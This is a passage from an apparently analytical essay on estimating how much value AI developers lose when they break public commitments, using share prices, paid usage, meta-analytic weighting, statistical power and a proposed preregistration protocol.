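For later events, harm to xAI is hard to detect in SpaceX's share price because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If xAI makes up a fifth of SpaceX's value, and SpaceX's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percent a day, the minimum detectable loss over three days is 19 percent of SpaceX's value, or 97 percent of xAI's.

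SpaceX may profit when xAI loses customers. AiSeek reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. If people left Grok for Claude, Anthropic might need more computing power, and its payments to SpaceX would offset some of the money xAI lost.

SpaceX's share price could soon become an even poorer guide to xAI. Xinhua cites a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX is close to merging with Tesla. If Tesla were worth as much as SpaceX, xAI would make up a tenth of the combined company, down from a fifth of SpaceX, and the share price would also reflect Musk's effect on Tesla's customers. Quarterly accounts would be a better source on xAI if they listed its revenue separately.

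## Combining the measures and judging a finding of no loss

Suppose a developer breaks a promise and three researchers estimate the damage as a percentage of the company's value. One gets 6 percent from private share prices, another gets 2 percent from paid usage, and the third gets 10 percent from a parent company's stock. These are competing estimates of the same loss, so adding them to get 18 percent would count it more than once. A company's value is the present value of its future profits, so a fall in its share price already reflects the customers and staff that investors expect it to lose.

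Researchers can add figures together only if each one measures a separate part of the loss, such as lost sales or higher costs. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a summary of research on fraudulent companies, puts the average damage from lost sales at $104 million and from higher selling and administrative costs at $138 million. Fines and class-action settlements averaged only $13.6 million. Counting lost sales alone would have missed 57 percent of the loss that customers caused. Similarly, an AI developer that replaced its lost customers through heavy advertising would look almost unharmed in usage data.

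Even parts that look separate can overlap. If resignations delay a new model and the developer loses subscriptions because of the delay, the total should include those lost subscriptions only once.

### Converting each measure to a percentage of company value

| Measure | Conversion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Private share price | Take the percentage change in the price per share | The shares that traded are typical of all shares |
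| Parent's or investor's stock | Divide the abnormal return by the look-through exposure | The event affects the parent only through its stake |
| Paid usage | Multiply the percentage lost by the share of company value that depends on it | The researcher knows how long the loss will last |
| Pay premium | Divide the present value of the extra pay by the company's value | The researcher knows how long the premium will last |

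App removals and trust surveys need an extra step, because the researcher must first estimate how many paying customers they represent.

The conversion of paid usage is the most fragile:

Loss in value = u × p × k

Here u is the percentage of usage lost, p is the share of the company's value that comes from the products measured, and k is the share of that value that the company would earn before customers return. Suppose usage falls by 5 percent, with a standard error of 3.75 points. If p is 0.5 and k is 0.8, the company loses 2 percent of its value, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

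If customers instead return within a year, k might be only 0.05. The same data then imply a loss of about 0.1 percent with a standard error of about 0.1. Assuming a short-lived loss makes the estimate smaller and apparently far more precise, even though the researcher has learned nothing new. A careful study would therefore report results for several values of k.

Past cases are a poor guide to k. According to calculations in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Boeing 737's share of combined 737 and Airbus A320 family deliveries fell from 48 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. By 2024 it had recovered to 31 percent, regaining just over half of the loss. But regulators had grounded the MAX, so legal restrictions rather than reputational damage caused much of the loss. Airlines also order aircraft years ahead, while ChatGPT subscribers can cancel every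 month.

### Weighting by precision

The three estimates differ greatly in precision, so a simple average would be wasteful. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook published by the medical research organisation Cochrane, describe inverse-variance weighting. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

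Combined estimate = Σ(estimate ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE²)

Standard error = √(1 ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE²))

The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Measure | Estimated loss | Standard error | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private share prices | 6% | 8 | 3% |
| Paid usage | 2% | 1.5 | 96% |
| Parent's stock | 10% | 15 | 1% |
| Combined | 2.2% | 1.5 | 100% |

The 95 percent range runs from a loss of 5.1 percent to a gain of 0.7 percent. A simple average would have given a loss of 6 percent with a standard error of 5.7.

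A standard error of 8 for private shares is not especially pessimistic. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion in September, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

Adding the two share-price measures reduces the standard error only from 1.50 to 1.47 before rounding. A researcher who said that three independent measures pointed to a loss of about 2 percent would in effect be reporting one measure, which depends on an assumption about k.

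The method also assumes that the errors are independent and that all three estimates measure the same loss. Deeks and colleagues describe a random-effects version that allows for real differences in what the estimates measure. It would give the same result here, because 6 and 10 percent are both within about half a standard error of 2.2 percent. But with only three estimates this imprecise, even a large real difference could go unnoticed.

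### The smallest loss the study could detect

A study normally reports a loss as statistically significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Its estimates scatter around the true loss, and 80 percent of them are higher than the true loss minus 0.84 standard errors. For four studies in five to pass the threshold, the true loss must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors:

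Minimum detectable loss = 2.8 × 1.47 = 4.1 percent

That is $35 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in the spring and summer of 2026, and $51 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

If a broken AI promise cost a developer 2.3 percent of its value, the average reputational loss in the British customer and investor cases, the hypothetical study would detect it only 35 percent of the time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward a Better Understanding of Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2016) describes the same problem in court cases about a single company's shares. The usual standard keeps false positives below 5 percent but produces very many false negatives.

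Low power also exaggerates the losses that researchers find, as *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) points out. In the hypothetical study, an estimated loss has to exceed 2.9 percent to be significant, so if the true loss is 2.3 percent, the significant estimates average 3.9 percent. Published findings about AI scandals could therefore overstate the typical penalty if journals and newspapers mostly ignore null results.

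A less noisy outcome can make smaller effects detectable. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment that added about 100 downloads to programs' counts to see whether other people would then download those programs. The experiment could reliably detect a change in average downloads only if it was at least 83 percent of the mean, but for the median program it could detect a change of 0.4 percent. A researcher could likewise track the median business customer's spending on a developer's models, but this would miss the departure of a few very large customers, who may provide much of the revenue.

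### What "no visible loss" can mean

Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, divides null results into two types. A bounded null has a confidence interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. A vacuous null has an interval that still includes such effects, so it establishes nothing. Telling them apart requires deciding how large an effect must be to matter, a step authors often leave out. Tan cites Fitzgerald's audit of 135 economics papers with null findings, in which between one-third and two-thirds could not rule out economically significant effects.

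The hypothetical study rules out a loss of 10 percent of the company's value, so it would refute a claim that the scandal had been a financial catastrophe, but it can't rule out a loss of 2.3 percent.

The loss that matters for deterrence may be much smaller still. Suppose OpenAI could release a model six weeks early by skipping tests it had promised, and the model would add 10 percent to its annualized revenue of $50 billion. The early release would bring in about $580 million. A reputational loss of that size would cancel out the gain if the breach were certain to become public, yet it is only 0.07 percent of $852 billion. The study could reliably detect only a loss 60 times as large. (Beating a rival to market might be worth far more than six weeks of revenue, in which case the penalty would have to be larger too.)

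So a study like this can't support a conclusion either way about whether broken AI commitments go unpunished. It fails to rule out a penalty, but that isn't evidence that a penalty exists.

A finding of no visible loss has four possible explanations. The simplest is that nobody changed their behavior, perhaps because the promise protected people who don't deal with the company. Another is that the penalty may have been real but too small to detect. Whether such a penalty could still deter a developer depends on what the breach was worth to the developer.

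Investors may also have expected the breach, in which case the share price would have fallen before it happened. Usage data can help identify this case, because customers seldom cancel over a promise the company has not yet broken. If paid usage fell after the breach but the share price did not, that would suggest investors had expected it.

Finally, growth may have hidden the loss. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 77 percent in the year to September 2026. If a scandal had permanently cost the company 4.1 percent of its revenue, growth without the scandal would have been about 85 percent. That difference is easy to miss when growth is uneven. According to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, growth slowed in the first half of the year and accelerated after a model launch in June.

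People have underestimated reputational penalties before. Before Karpoff and colleagues measured the cost of accounting fraud, many commentators wrongly thought that companies got off lightly. Only 231 of the 585 companies in the sample paid a fine or civil settlement, but share prices fell so far on the first day that the losses were hard to miss. No one has found anything comparable after a broken AI commitment.

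### What repeated null results would add

A null result from one weak study is weak evidence, but ten such results together can be strong evidence. *On Statistical Non-Significance* (Abadie, 2018) shows that failing to find an effect can change a reasonable reader's beliefs more than finding one, especially in large samples. A precise study will nearly always detect an effect that isn't close to zero, so a null result is surprising unless the effect is tiny.

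Imprecise studies can be persuasive together if there are enough of them. Suppose a reader thinks a loss of 2.3 percent and no loss at all are equally likely. The hypothetical study would produce a null result 65 percent of the time if the loss were 2.3 percent and 95 percent if there were none. The probability of the 2.3 percent loss then drops from 50 percent to 41 percent after one null result, 13 percent after five, and 2 percent after ten.

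Averaging the ten estimates would be better still, because it would lower the minimum detectable loss from 4.1 to 1.3 percent. An average near zero would suggest that the penalty is weak, particularly where promises protect third parties, since the British study found no measurable loss in such cases.

This argument is weak because it treats the ten studies' errors as independent. An earlier edition of the Cochrane handbook distinguishes imprecision from bias, an error that would remain on average however often researchers repeated the study. Suppose the true loss is 2.3 percent and every study understates it by 2 percentage points. The ten studies will then average a loss of about 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent range from a gain of 0.6 percent to a loss of 1.2 percent. That range excludes the true loss, and further studies with the same bias would make researchers more confident in the wrong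 answer.

Studies of AI developers could easily share such a flaw, because many would use rival developers as the comparison group, and a scandal can hurt rivals too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites an estimate that other German carmakers lost 23.5 percent of their annual US sales because of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, even after counting the buyers they gained from Volkswagen. Comparing Volkswagen with those carmakers would have hidden much of its loss.

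Timing is another possible source of shared bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, find that the usual methods work well for short windows around events with random timing, but can fail in volatile markets, over long windows, and when the timing of events depends on market conditions. They re-examined a published finding that political connections were valuable to companies during the 2008 financial crisis, and the effect disappeared when they used synthetic control methods. If AI developers tend to admit bad news while AI stocks are rising, and the benchmark misses part of that rise, every study will understate the loss.

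A finding of no loss also depends on which companies were studied. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites research showing that companies with good reputations suffer larger penalties for each incident. Ten null results for developers that few people trusted would be poor evidence of what a more trusted developer could lose.

A finding is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree on it than when ten similar studies do. Researchers should report the share-price and usage results separately as well as combined, because the usage results dominate the average.

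### A protocol for the next event

A researcher who chooses the method after a scandal can usually find the answer she wants. Five event windows and four data sources give her 20 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent and the scandal had no effect, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A defender of the company could just as easily pick an analysis that found nothing.

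Preregistration, publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting and analysing the data, limits this freedom. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) objects that it doesn't work for studies of existing data, because researchers may have looked at the data before writing the plan. That objection applies to the Pentagon contract and the 2026 training pauses, but not to future events.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that preregistration is unnecessary if researchers explain their choices, share their data and code, and show that other reasonable methods give the same result. But much of the best data on AI developers, such as card-payment panels and app estimates, belongs to companies that sell it, so outsiders often can't rerun the analysis. This makes preregistration more useful.

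A workable plan could look like this:

| Item | Choice to publish in advance |
|---|---|
| Events | Every case in which a developer admits breaking a written public commitment, or a court or regulator finds that it did |
| Groups | Promises that protect customers, staff or third parties |
| Date | The first public report, in the stock exchange's time zone |
| Windows | Three trading days for listed shares, 30 days on each side for private sales, and three and 12 months for paid usage |
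| Release calendar | Flagship launches by a fixed list of developers, with separate results for events that have a launch in the window |
| Data | One named supplier and one substitute for each measure |
| Conversion | The look-through exposure on the day before the event, and results for losses lasting one year, five years and permanently |
| Smallest loss that matters | 2.3 percent of company value |

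The plan also needs a date for switching from OpenAI's private share prices to its listed ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Researchers should run the same analysis on perhaps 100 ordinary dates. The spread of those results would show how noisy the method is, and an average far from zero would reveal a bias. This check can't catch biases that arise only around scandals, such as when a developer brings forward a launch to distract from bad news.

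A study that also follows shares for months should add up the daily abnormal returns instead of comparing compounded returns. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show that compounding makes a volatile share appear to lag a steadier index even if both have the same average daily return. If the daily standard deviation is 4 percent for the share and 1 percent for the index, the typical gap after 60 trading days is about 4.5 percent, which is more than the minimum detectable loss in the hypothetical study.

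Before anyone sees the result, the plan should specify how to read it. A 95 percent range made up entirely of losses would count as evidence of a penalty. A range that excluded losses of 2.3 percent or more would count against a penalty large enough to matter. If the range met both conditions, the penalty would be real but small, and if it met neither, the study would be inconclusive.

By this standard the hypothetical study is inconclusive. It would be inconclusive even if the combined estimate were exactly zero, because the range would still include a loss of 2.9 percent. If the true loss is zero, researchers would need four independent events of the same quality for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of 2.3 percent. Ruling out the 0.07 percent loss from the deterrence example would take about 3,700 events.

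Shared bias increases the number of events needed. If it could hide a loss of one percentage point, ruling out a loss of 2.3 percent would take ten events instead of four. Armour and colleagues could use only 40 of their 83 cases, and at that rate ten usable events would require about 20 broken commitments. If the shared bias could be as large as 2.3 percentage points, no number of events would be enough.
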